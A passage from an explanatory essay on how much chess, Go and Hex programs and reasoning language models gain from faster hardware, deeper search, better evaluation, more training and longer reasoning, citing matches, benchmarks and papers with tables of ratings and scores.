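| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 61 | 67 |
| Balanced | 10 seconds | 41 | 64 |
| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 39 | 57 |
| Balanced | 60 seconds | 22 | 52 |

In one-minute games, doubling the thinking time seems to add almost twice as much Elo from unbalanced openings as from balanced ones, but the pair scores differ by only about a tenth. The Elo difference is mostly an artefact of draws. Going from 10 to 60 seconds lowers Elo per doubling by 36% to 48%, but lowers the pair score by only 16% to 19%. Extra time therefore becomes less valuable as programs search more, but ordinary Elo makes the decline look two or three times as steep as it is.

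Blass (2026) writes in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most* that the best programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed. He gives no measurements, but a small match reported in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* fits his claim. A copy of Stockfish given ten times as much time as its opponent won 3 games, drew 37 and lost none, a gain of 26 Elo, or 8 per doubling. A participant in the same discussion suggested that a doubling might be worth 36 points from one set of openings and 100 or more from a seriously unbalanced set.

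In November 2020 Laskos, whose formula had closely matched Komodo's ratings, gave up on general statements about the gain from doubling the time control. He wrote in the *Doubling of time control* thread that the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and the treatment of draws, and makes sense only under precisely defined conditions. He added that a program that never makes a losing mistake could have a lower rating than an imperfect one that is better at setting traps for weak opponents.

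### KataGo

Go provides a check on this because draws are rare. White receives extra points for moving second, usually a number ending in a half, which prevents ties. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program in the early 2020s, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It then examines promising continuations one at a time. Each pass through this search is called a visit, or playout, and usually adds one new position.

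*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates how KataGo's strength grows with the number of visits. Without search, KataGo was about as good as a weak professional, with a rating of around 2738. Compared with no search, eight playouts a move added 325 Elo, and 512 added 1,762, bringing the rating to 4500. The best human player was then rated 3845. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) puts a modified version of KataGo at 5017 with 4,096 visits, and the original network 107 points higher.

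These figures imply gains of about 108 points per doubling up to 8 playouts, 240 from 8 to 512, and 208 from 512 to 4,096. Wang and colleagues describe the relationship as approximately logarithmic, which is fair over 12 doublings, though the gain per doubling varies. A version that uses a different kind of network, a vision transformer, gained 111 points when its limit rose from 32,768 to 65,536 visits. None of these programs' gains fell nearly as much as Stockfish's, which dropped from hundreds of points per doubling to a couple of dozen. However, most of the ratings come from matches between programs, and extending them to the human scale assumes that a player who beats another will also beat everyone the other can beat.

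KataGo's search method isn't the main reason for the contrast with chess. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess program of the same type and rated it against Stockfish 13 with fixed numbers of positions.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1658 | – |
| 100 | 2456 | – |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 57 |
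| 100,000 | 3251 | 41 |

Here the gain shrinks much as it does for Komodo, so the flattening may be largely due to chess itself, which has many draws. The network is also far smaller than KataGo's, which could contribute.

### Errors that survive a long search

KataGo's rating measures its strength against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

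The researchers then gave KataGo more and more search, while the attacker kept 600 visits a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo was 623 Elo points behind the attacker at 4,096 visits a move and 164 behind at 10 million, which takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer. That is a gain of about 41 points per doubling of visits, a fifth of what a doubling added in ordinary games. If the rate continued, KataGo would need roughly 160 million visits a move to match the attacker. These estimates are rough because the two longest searches have only 50 games each, and KataGo ran many search threads at once to finish them, which tends to weaken its play.

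A human who sees that the ring is in danger can defend it at once, so the difficulty lies in how KataGo's network represents such positions. Search helps only when it happens to follow the line as far as the capture, and the network's confident evaluation makes search less likely to explore that line. KataGo is like the person in the diffusion model who misreads the evidence, except that enough search can eventually correct KataGo's error.

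For a while, training was more effective than search. KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this kind, and a later version with 32 visits won all 50 of its games against the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games against it with 100,000 visits.

### More processors or faster ones

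Stockfish can search a position with several threads that run on different processors and share their results in a common table. Its developers compared eight threads with a single thread given eight times as much time.

| Time per game | Gain from eight threads | Gain from eight times as long | Share obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 327 | 393 | 83% |
| 60 seconds | 179 | 218 | 82% |

The figure of 393 is the sum of two match results, while the other figures come from direct matches. Since the first doublings add the most, 82% of the gain is equivalent to running one processor at most 5.5 times as fast. Later tests measured positions examined instead of time. In short games, 64 threads had to examine about twice as many positions as a single thread to play equally well, so they were equivalent to about one thread running 32 times as fast. This loss shrinks as games get longer.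 The developers extrapolated to major computer tournaments, and their result suggests that more than 300 threads could work at 80% efficiency or better.

Braun found that running searches in parallel weakens a program much more when it makes few searches per move. His program uses the results of earlier searches to decide where to look, and when it runs 16 at once, each starts without the results of those still in progress. With 1,000 searches a move, this made matches about 11 times as fast and lowered the program's rating by about 45 Elo, which was within the margin of error. With 100 searches a move, the rating fell by about 235 Elo. Sixteen searches are a much larger share of 100 than of 1,000, so more of the decisions about where to look rest on out-of-date information.

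Game search is therefore more like the exhaustive searches that are easy to split across processors than like Rule 110, where extra processors don't help. Fast serial processing still has an advantage, but in chess it is modest once the program has enough work to keep many processors busy.

### The price of the next 200 points

If every doubling adds G points, a speedup of k adds G × log₂ k. At 70 points per doubling, running ten times as fast adds about 233 points and running a thousand times as fast adds 698. At 200 points per doubling, roughly KataGo's rate, the same speedups add 664 and 1,993. The gains have no ceiling, but each further gain of the same size multiplies the speed required. At 70 points per doubling, gaining 200 points takes a 7.2-fold speedup, and gaining another 200 requires a further 7.2-fold speedup, or 52-fold in all.

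If each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last, equal gains require ever larger speedups. In Laskos's formula for chess programs, a doubling adds 100 × t^(−0.15) points, where t is the number of seconds per move before the doubling. A program that starts at one second a move then gains about 653 points from a thousandfold speedup, nearly as much as it would at a fixed 70 points per doubling. But its first 200 points take a 4.3-fold speedup, the second 200 a further 6.6-fold, the third 14-fold and the fourth 83-fold. Under this formula, its total gain can never exceed about 1,013 points, however fast the processor.

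## How much chess and Go programs gain from better evaluation and search

A program could gain another 200 rating points without a faster processor by searching more selectively, so that it spends less time on bad moves, or by evaluating positions more accurately where its search stops. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a 2008 game in which fast search didn't make up for inaccurate evaluation. The program Rybka had more material than its opponent, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, in a position full of blocked pawns. Rybka overvalued the extra material, avoided a draw by repetition and eventually lost.

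A tester can measure the gain from better software by running different programs at the same speed, or by slowing a new program down until it plays no better than an old one.

### Stockfish on a 1994 computer

Hippke did the second of these in 2020, before the tests of Stockfish 8 described in the last section. For *Measuring hardware overhang*, he reduced the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine until its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. Hippke ran about 10,000 matches against slowed copies of the program and against older programs, whose known ratings set the scale. He then used old benchmarks to convert the number of positions examined into millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

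Stockfish 8 needed about 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level. A desktop PC with a 100 MHz 486 processor, a model introduced in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. Deep Blue, by contrast, had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built specially for chess.

Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 at about 100,000 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 2019 computer. At 68 MIPS, which is about 1,470 times slower, or 10.5 halvings, its rating was 550 points lower, a loss of 52 points per halving. Hippke estimated that software improvements since Deep Blue were equivalent to a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. At 52 points per doubling, that is about 350 to 520 Elo. The advantage of newer software shrinks on even older computers, because no program can do much on a very slow machine.

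Hippke didn't run the program on a real 486. He put the error in his speed estimates at about 20%, and certainly below 50%, which is less than one doubling. The rating scale adds more uncertainty, because Kasparov's rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against programs. If the two scales differ by 100 points, the required speed changes almost fourfold. Hippke also gave the slowed program as much memory as the fast one, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old machines.

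### Eight years of progress in Stockfish

In 2021 Hippke tried the reverse experiment, giving an old program the speed of a modern computer. He began with Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the gap was too wide to measure. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he therefore compared two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart.

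Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same period, good desktop processors went from examining 10 million positions a second to 78 million, about eight times as many. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation raised its strength by 189 points.

The share of the gap that faster hardware closes depends on the rating list. On CCRL's list, which includes many different programs, the two versions were 379 points apart, so the 189 points from hardware close 50% of the gap. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which match new versions against old ones, the gap was 631 points, and hardware closes 30%. Testing against old versions inflates the gap, because a new version tends to gain more against its predecessor than against other programs.

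Hippke concluded that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the progress and software the rest. But both lists aim to compare versions at equal speed, so the whole gap between versions is due to software, and the gain from hardware comes on top of it. Stockfish 13 on a 2021 computer was about as strong as Stockfish 3 would have been on a machine 256 times as fast as a 2013 computer. Software accounts for a factor of 32 (five doublings) and hardware for a factor of 8 (three doublings), so software contributed 63% of the doublings.

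The numbers aren't fully consistent. Three doublings added 63 points each, and two more at that rate would bring the total to 315, which is less than either measure of the gap. Hippke tested only blitz games of 30 seconds or less, though he expected the result to hold in longer games. He thought about 100 games were enough for a useful result, but a single match of that length has a margin of error of roughly 50 points, which is most of the gain from a doubling. His range of 30 to 35 times is therefore probably too narrow.

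### Slower programs that won

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. Like KataGo, it guides its search with a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, or 875 times as many. In 100 games at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%, which is equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo.

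A minute's search would have overfilled Stockfish's table of positions, which had only one gigabyte of memory. AlphaZero's lead was smaller in a longer match, reported in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *AlphaZero* (2018). Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest, a lead of 52 Elo. It again examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish.

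AlphaZero still used more than a thousandth of Stockfish's computation, because evaluating one position with its network takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's old evaluation did. Both programs had 44 processor cores in the 2018 match, and AlphaZero also had four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The match shows that a program can gain by spending more computation on each position and examining fewer positions. AlphaZero's strength also grew more with thinking time than Stockfish's did, so its better evaluation seems to have made extra time more useful.

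AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ran on 48 TPUs. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, ran on four and won all 100 games against it, so its advantage did not come from more hardware. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, traced part of the improvement to the design of the network. They trained several networks on the same set of games and gave each five seconds a move. Changing how the layers connect added more than 600 Elo. Using one network instead of two to suggest moves and judge positions added about another 600, partly because it saved computation. At KataGo's rate of about 200 points per doubling, a program would have to run 64 times as fast to gain those 1,200 points from speed.

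Stockfish became slower but stronger in August 2020, when its developers added a small neural network that could replace the evaluation function experts had written by hand. After each move, the program recalculates only the affected part of the network, which keeps it fast enough for a deep search. According to Lichess, Stockfish evaluates 2.25 million positions with the network in the time it takes to evaluate 4 million without it, a 44% loss of speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* still reports a gain of 93 Elo over 60,000 games of about ten seconds a side.

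In the last section's figures, eight times as much time added 393 points in games of that length, or 131 per doubling. The loss of speed, 0.83 doublings, should have taken away about 109 points, so the better evaluation must have added about 200. The net gain of 93 points is roughly equivalent to running the old program 1.6 times as fast.

Further training soon raised the gain to more than 100 Elo points over Stockfish 11. In *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, Copeland equates this to about two years of normal progress. A 600-game tournament on Chess.com found almost no difference between the old version, the new one and a third program, which shows that testers need many games to detect such gains.

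### Playing without search

A policy network proposes moves directly from a position. It can play without search if the program makes the move to which the network gives the highest probability. The table compares three programs with and without search. The Go and chess ratings are on different scales.

| Program | Policy network alone | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3055 | 5185 | 2,130 |
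| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |

AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong without search as AlphaGo Fan was with it. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, searched on 176 graphics processors and had a rating of 3144. Training had therefore made up for almost all of the older program's search. Search still raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points. In an earlier run with a smaller network, 1,600 steps of search took 0.4 seconds, so the five seconds a move in this test probably allowed about 10,000 steps. Going from one step to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 160 points on average.

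The chess figures come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, each had 400 steps of search, or 8.6 doublings. Search added 81 points per doubling for AlphaZero and 65 for Leela. Leela's network without search was only 178 points weaker than AlphaZero with search.

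Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to predict Stockfish's evaluations. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million online games, which produced 15.3 billion examples. Their largest network estimates the result of each legal move and plays the best one, without searching through the opponent's replies. Most positions that arise in a new game are absent from the training data, so the network can't have memorised the answers for them.

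The network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level on Lichess, in fast games against people there, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. A real gap of 596 points between two players would give the stronger one odds of 31 to one, so at least one of these ratings poorly predicts how the network would do in the other pool. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. People resign when clearly losing, while programs play on and sometimes escape. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. And the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more severely than people do.

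In winning positions, the network could switch between several good plans without finishing the game, so when its five best moves all seemed certain to win, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them. In the program tournament, Stockfish with the time limit used for training was rated 2711, 412 points above the network that had learned from it, so the network had learned much but not all of what Stockfish finds by searching.

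Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, got better results by changing how the network represents the board. The 2024 network takes a position as a line of text. Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares matter to each other, such as those a rook's move apart. Chessformer reached 2374 in a similar tournament using 7.6 billion operations a move, while the 2024 network reached 2299 using 427 billion, or 56 times as many. The 75-point lead is only slightly larger than its margin of error, but Chessformer was 278 points ahead of an older type of network of the same size. When Leela's developers used it with search, it added more than 100 Elo and helped Leela win several tournaments whose fields included Stockfish.

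Without search, Chessformer is much weaker on long calculations. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested it on positions with a forced checkmate.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The model was then trained further by playing itself without search, since it had originally learned to imitate a program that searches. The best version gained about 17 Elo (±8) and solved 81% of the mates in four. Because it was the best of many versions, some of the gain may be luck. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved 96.8% of a large puzzle set, up from 93.9%, but became 258 Elo weaker in games. A high score on tactical puzzles is therefore weak evidence of strong play.

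Miłosz and colleagues decline to call any of these networks grandmasters. The evidence of how well the networks play against people consists of online blitz games and a 5–0 result against one player rated above 2100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Nobody has tested the networks in slow tournament games, where people have time to calculate.

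### Look-ahead inside the network

The networks seem to do some looking ahead even without search, so comparing play with and without search may not cleanly separate the contribution of representation from that of processing steps. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's policy network represents the move it would make after the opponent's reply, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't.

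For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position, for example by removing a piece, so that a different move became attractive. They ran the network on both positions and copied its internal values for a single square from the altered position into the original. If the square held important information, the network became less likely to choose the right move. The square the network would move to on its second turn was unusually important. Copying the values for that square in one of the later layers would reduce a 50% probability of choosing the right move to about 13% on average, while copying those for the most influential of the remaining squares would reduce it to about 37%.

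Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the move after the opponent's reply from the network's internal values, and it did so with 92% accuracy. They chose difficult positions with one clearly best line, so the results show only that the network sometimes looks ahead. They found no sign that it searches through many alternatives as Stockfish does.

Each layer of Leela's network works on the output of the previous one, so the layers are serial steps. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. Its rating with those moves was 609 after the first layer, 1082 after the eleventh and 2268 after the last. Training rewards only the final output, so the earlier ratings may understate what those layers have computed.

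More steps didn't always help. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was a different one, usually a safer move instead of a sacrifice. The look-ahead still worked in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to make it less cautious, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of the result was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. Looking one move ahead and comparing the two positions would therefore have corrected nearly all of these mistakes.

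A faster processor gets through the 15 layers sooner, but the network still has only 15. The saved time improves the move only if the program also searches, or if the network can run repeatedly on its own output. Researchers have studied the second possibility in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck by pushing one into a corner. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested a network that carries its internal state from one step to the next. The network solved more levels when it had to wait a few steps before its first move, and the gain was largest on levels with long solutions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that such a network forms an internal plan and refines it during the wait. Nobody had programmed the network to search, so it must have learned during training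 how to use extra serial steps.

### Exchanging training for search

If training can replace some search, it should be possible to measure how much search a given amount of training replaces. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes using AlphaZero's method and saved copies during training. He then had selected copies play on a nine-by-nine board and varied the number of positions they examined before each move from 1 to 512.

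Ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much test-time compute, which is the computation a trained program uses while playing. If a network needs to examine 225 positions a move to reach a certain strength, one with ten times the training needs 15 and one with a hundred times the training needs only one. In symbols,

test-time compute needed ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18)

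where 1.18 is log₁₀ 15. Read the other way, running a Hex program 15 times as fast is worth as much as training it ten times as long. The exchange stops at one position a move, because the program has to run its network at least once.

Jones had expected much less test-time compute to be needed than this, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might arise. But training happens once and benefits every later game, so it is the better use of compute for a program that will play often enough.

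He also found that ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo, until the program approached perfect play. Paul Christiano pointed out to him that a simple model gives a similar result. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with k times as much computation then has k-to-one odds of winning, which is a lead of 400 log₁₀ k Elo points, or 400 for a tenfold increase and 120 for a doubling. Jones suggests that playing Hex may amount to drawing from a pool of strategies and using the best one, but he calls the match a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

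*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength in Connect Four and Pentago grew much more slowly with training computation than it did in Hex. The difference may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. The study didn't measure how training computation trades off against search, so Jones's figure of 15 may apply only to Hex on small boards.

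Even a hundred times as many searches can fail to make up for a weaker network. Braun trained a much smaller chess network to imitate his large one. With 100,000 searches a move, the small network reached a rating of 2873, while the large one reached 2925 with only 1,000. Each search takes less computation with the small network, so the difference in total computation was less than a hundredfold.

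### The computation behind better evaluations

Almost all the better evaluations in this section came from large amounts of computation, much of it search. AlphaZero learned by playing itself. It used search to choose each move, then adjusted its network to better predict those moves without search. The improved network made the next search stronger. Generating these games took 5,000 TPUs, although the finished program needed only four.

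The same is true of the other programs. Stockfish's first neural evaluation learned from searches of millions of positions, and Stockfish 14's learned from billions, some of them evaluated by Leela, according to Stockfish's release notes. Generating the examples for the 2024 network took 8,864 days of processor time, or about 24 years. Chessformer learned from games in which Leela examined about 600 positions per move. Monroe and colleagues found that the type of network used to play those games made almost no difference, and suggest that the strength of the search-assisted play is what matters.

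Even Hippke's result for the 1994 PC partly reflects later hardware. Stockfish's developers use thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 proposed changes a year and keep those that win more games. Stockfish 8 could have run on a 486, but programmers in 1994 had no computers fast enough to find its settings this way.

Only some of this computation required serial speed. Self-play games are largely independent, so thousands of chips can play them at the same time. Training the network is more serial, because each adjustment starts from the result of the last. AlphaZero's chess training took 700,000 such steps in about nine hours. On hardware a thousand times slower, it would have taken about a year, and few researchers would have waited for the result. A fast mind could similarly fit a lot of practice into a short time.

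Computation alone doesn't account for the improvements, though. The AlphaGo Zero networks that differed by 600 points were trained on the same games, and Chessformer beat networks that used more computation per move. People designed these networks by drawing on their knowledge of Go and chess as well as on testing.

More practice of the same kind can also leave errors in place. Besides the ring-building attacker, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It did much worse once KataGo could search even a little. But in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, three attacking programs that did no search won between 13 and 29% of their games against versions of KataGo that searched 512 positions a move.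 They exploited a weakness that millions of KataGo's practice games hadn't exposed.

Board games are also unusually easy to practise because the rules are exact, a computer can play a whole game in seconds or minutes, and the result is unambiguous. If each of AlphaZero's training steps had required a one-day laboratory experiment, training would have taken more than 1,900 years.

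## What language models gain from more reasoning steps

Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear result. Language models work on a much wider range of problems. People can choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, so they can measure what the extra steps add.

### How tokens become serial steps

A language model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers for every token it writes. A 60-layer model that answers immediately has only 60 serial steps to find the first word of its answer. A reasoning model writes out its working first, and 10,000 tokens of working allow up to 600,000 serial steps. This makes it possible to solve some inherently serial problems that a single pass can't.

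Repeating a computation doesn't always add depth in this way. Liu and colleagues prove that the usual kind of diffusion model, which refines its output over many rounds, can solve only shallow problems, however many rounds it runs.

Models learn to use the extra steps through reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. Many models now have an effort setting that controls roughly how much they reason.

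On faster hardware, an unchanged model gives the same answers sooner, apart from random variation in how it picks tokens. AI companies already sell this kind of speedup. Fable 5.2's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price per token, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The user gets better answers only by spending the saved time on more reasoning.

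The first widely known results of this kind came from OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. On the AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, which didn't reason at length, solved 12%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Two years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Training and reasoning length both changed in those two years, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

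### More effort or a newer model

Testing each model at several effort settings helps separate the two. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. The table compares two OpenAI models released eight weeks apart in 2026. The scores are from version 4.3.2 of the index and come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* and *GPT-6 Astra*.

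| Effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 | 46 | 13 |
| Medium | 39 | 50 | 11 |
| High | 42 | 51 | 9 |
| Extra high | 44 | 52 | 8 |
| Max | 47 | 53 | 6 |

Raising Sol's effort from low to max added 14 points to its score and increased its output from about 4,000 to about 29,000 tokens per task, a gain of about five points for each doubling of output. Switching from Sol to Astra at low effort added 13 points, nearly as much as the sevenfold increase in Sol's output.

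Astra may also do more computation per token. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of either model, but Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token. Astra's advantage is smaller at similar cost. At low effort it scores 46 and costs 82 cents a task, while Sol at high effort scores 42 and costs 81 cents.

A model that outscores its predecessor at a lower price gives stronger evidence of better training or design. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort, while costing half as much per token and 64% less per task. Prices are an imperfect measure of computation, though, because companies also set them to compete.

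The value of extra effort depends on the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, which dropped three tests and added others, including coding tasks graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the result. Astra's scores at low and max effort differed by seven points on the old version and 14 on the new one. The figures below come from the updated version of Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra*.

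| Effort | Score on version 5 | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Going by these times, if Astra ran 2.6 times as fast, a user who now has time only for low effort could use high effort instead and gain 12 points. A user who already has time for high effort would need it to run 2.4 times as fast to use max effort, which would add two points. The speedups needed are probably somewhat larger, because many of the tasks involve running programs or using other tools, and a faster model wouldn't shorten the time those take.

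The next model raised the score more than the last doubling of time did. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve on a separate index of coding agents. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of professional tasks, where it took 24 turns per task instead of 45. It may have stopped working too early.

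Better models can also make long reasoning more useful. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports scores of 38, 43, 47, 50 and 49 from the lowest effort setting to the highest. The best score took 110 million tokens. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 scored 65, took 44 minutes a task and used 275 million tokens in total. Since Fable 5.1 gained nothing from its last increase in effort, the extra tokens alone are unlikely to explain the 15-point improvement. According to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), Fable 5.2 is worth using only at high effort and is less efficient at medium and low. OpenAI's newer model had its largest advantage at low effort, so the effort level at which a new model helps most varies.

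### One long chain or many attempts

A user with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long chain of reasoning or on several separate attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If it succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, ten attempts give it a 1% chance, and a 50% chance takes about 690 attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cites several studies in which each further problem often took exponentially more computation after the easy ones were solved. The paper concludes that models have to spend more computation on individual answers to keep improving.

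*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 456 hard programming contest problems. In the serial version, the model wrote a program, looked for errors in it and revised it, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 programs independently and chose the one it judged most likely to be correct.

| Tokens per problem | Serial | Parallel | Both combined |
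|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (one attempt) | 34% | 34% | – |
| 160,000 | 49% | 45% | – |
| 500,000 | 55% | – | – |
| 7.6 million | – | – | 61% |

Serial revision did better than the other version at every budget they shared, because each round could correct specific errors in the previous program. It levelled off at about 55%. Running 16 serial threads in parallel added another six percentage points, probably because the threads tried different methods, but used 15 times as many tokens.

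Parallel attempts still finish sooner because they all run at once. A user with ordinary hardware and little time might therefore accept 45%. Hardware with enough serial speed would let the better method finish by the same deadline, a gain of four percentage points in this experiment.

Training added about as much as longer reasoning did. Before the main training, Zhang and colleagues taught one version of the model to judge whether programs were correct. With about 70,000 tokens per problem, that version solved 38% of the problems, and a version without the extra training solved 33%. Training also helped when the model had many attempts at each problem. In 256 attempts, an early version wrote at least one correct program for 57 to 59% of the problems, and a later version did so for 73%.

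Making several attempts at a problem helps only if the system can recognise a correct one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on maths, programming and agent tasks. One of them, Qwen3-Next, answered 38 of 60 maths problems correctly in at least one of three attempts, but chose a correct answer for only 30. Always using its first attempt would have given 31 correct answers.

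In programming, models can test their answers on the examples that come with the problem. Writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more examples raised the average score by 6.2 percentage points, adding 31 correct answers across the five models and losing none. Only two of the models could run the serial method, a single round of self-criticism and revision. Neither gained any correct answers, and one of them lost one.

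Zhang and colleagues' model had been trained to check and revise its own programs, while Yang and colleagues used two general models without special training, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. One of the general models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also solved 99 of the 100 problems on its first attempt, so it had almost no room to improve.

The maths results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash come close to a comparison at equal cost:

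| Method | Correct out of 60 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 46 | $0.051 |
| One attempt, criticism and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Three attempts and a vote | 50 | $0.144 |
| Three attempts and a choice by the same model | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 57 | $0.103 |

Each extra correct answer cost about the same with all three methods, so neither serial nor parallel work was clearly better value. Opus, the stronger model, was more accurate than all three and cost about as much as one revision. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is half the regular rate, the three-attempt methods become cheaper than Opus but are still less accurate.

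Yang and colleagues cite two studies of maths without outside feedback, by Ghosal et al. and Zeng et al., in which extending a single chain of reasoning beyond a certain length did worse than parallel attempts with the same number of tokens. On the evidence so far, serial work does better when each step produces useful feedback and the model has learned to use it. Parallel attempts do well when the model often succeeds anyway and a test that takes little compute can identify the right answer.

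### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra steps can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy from revision as

Δ = (1 − p)r − pd

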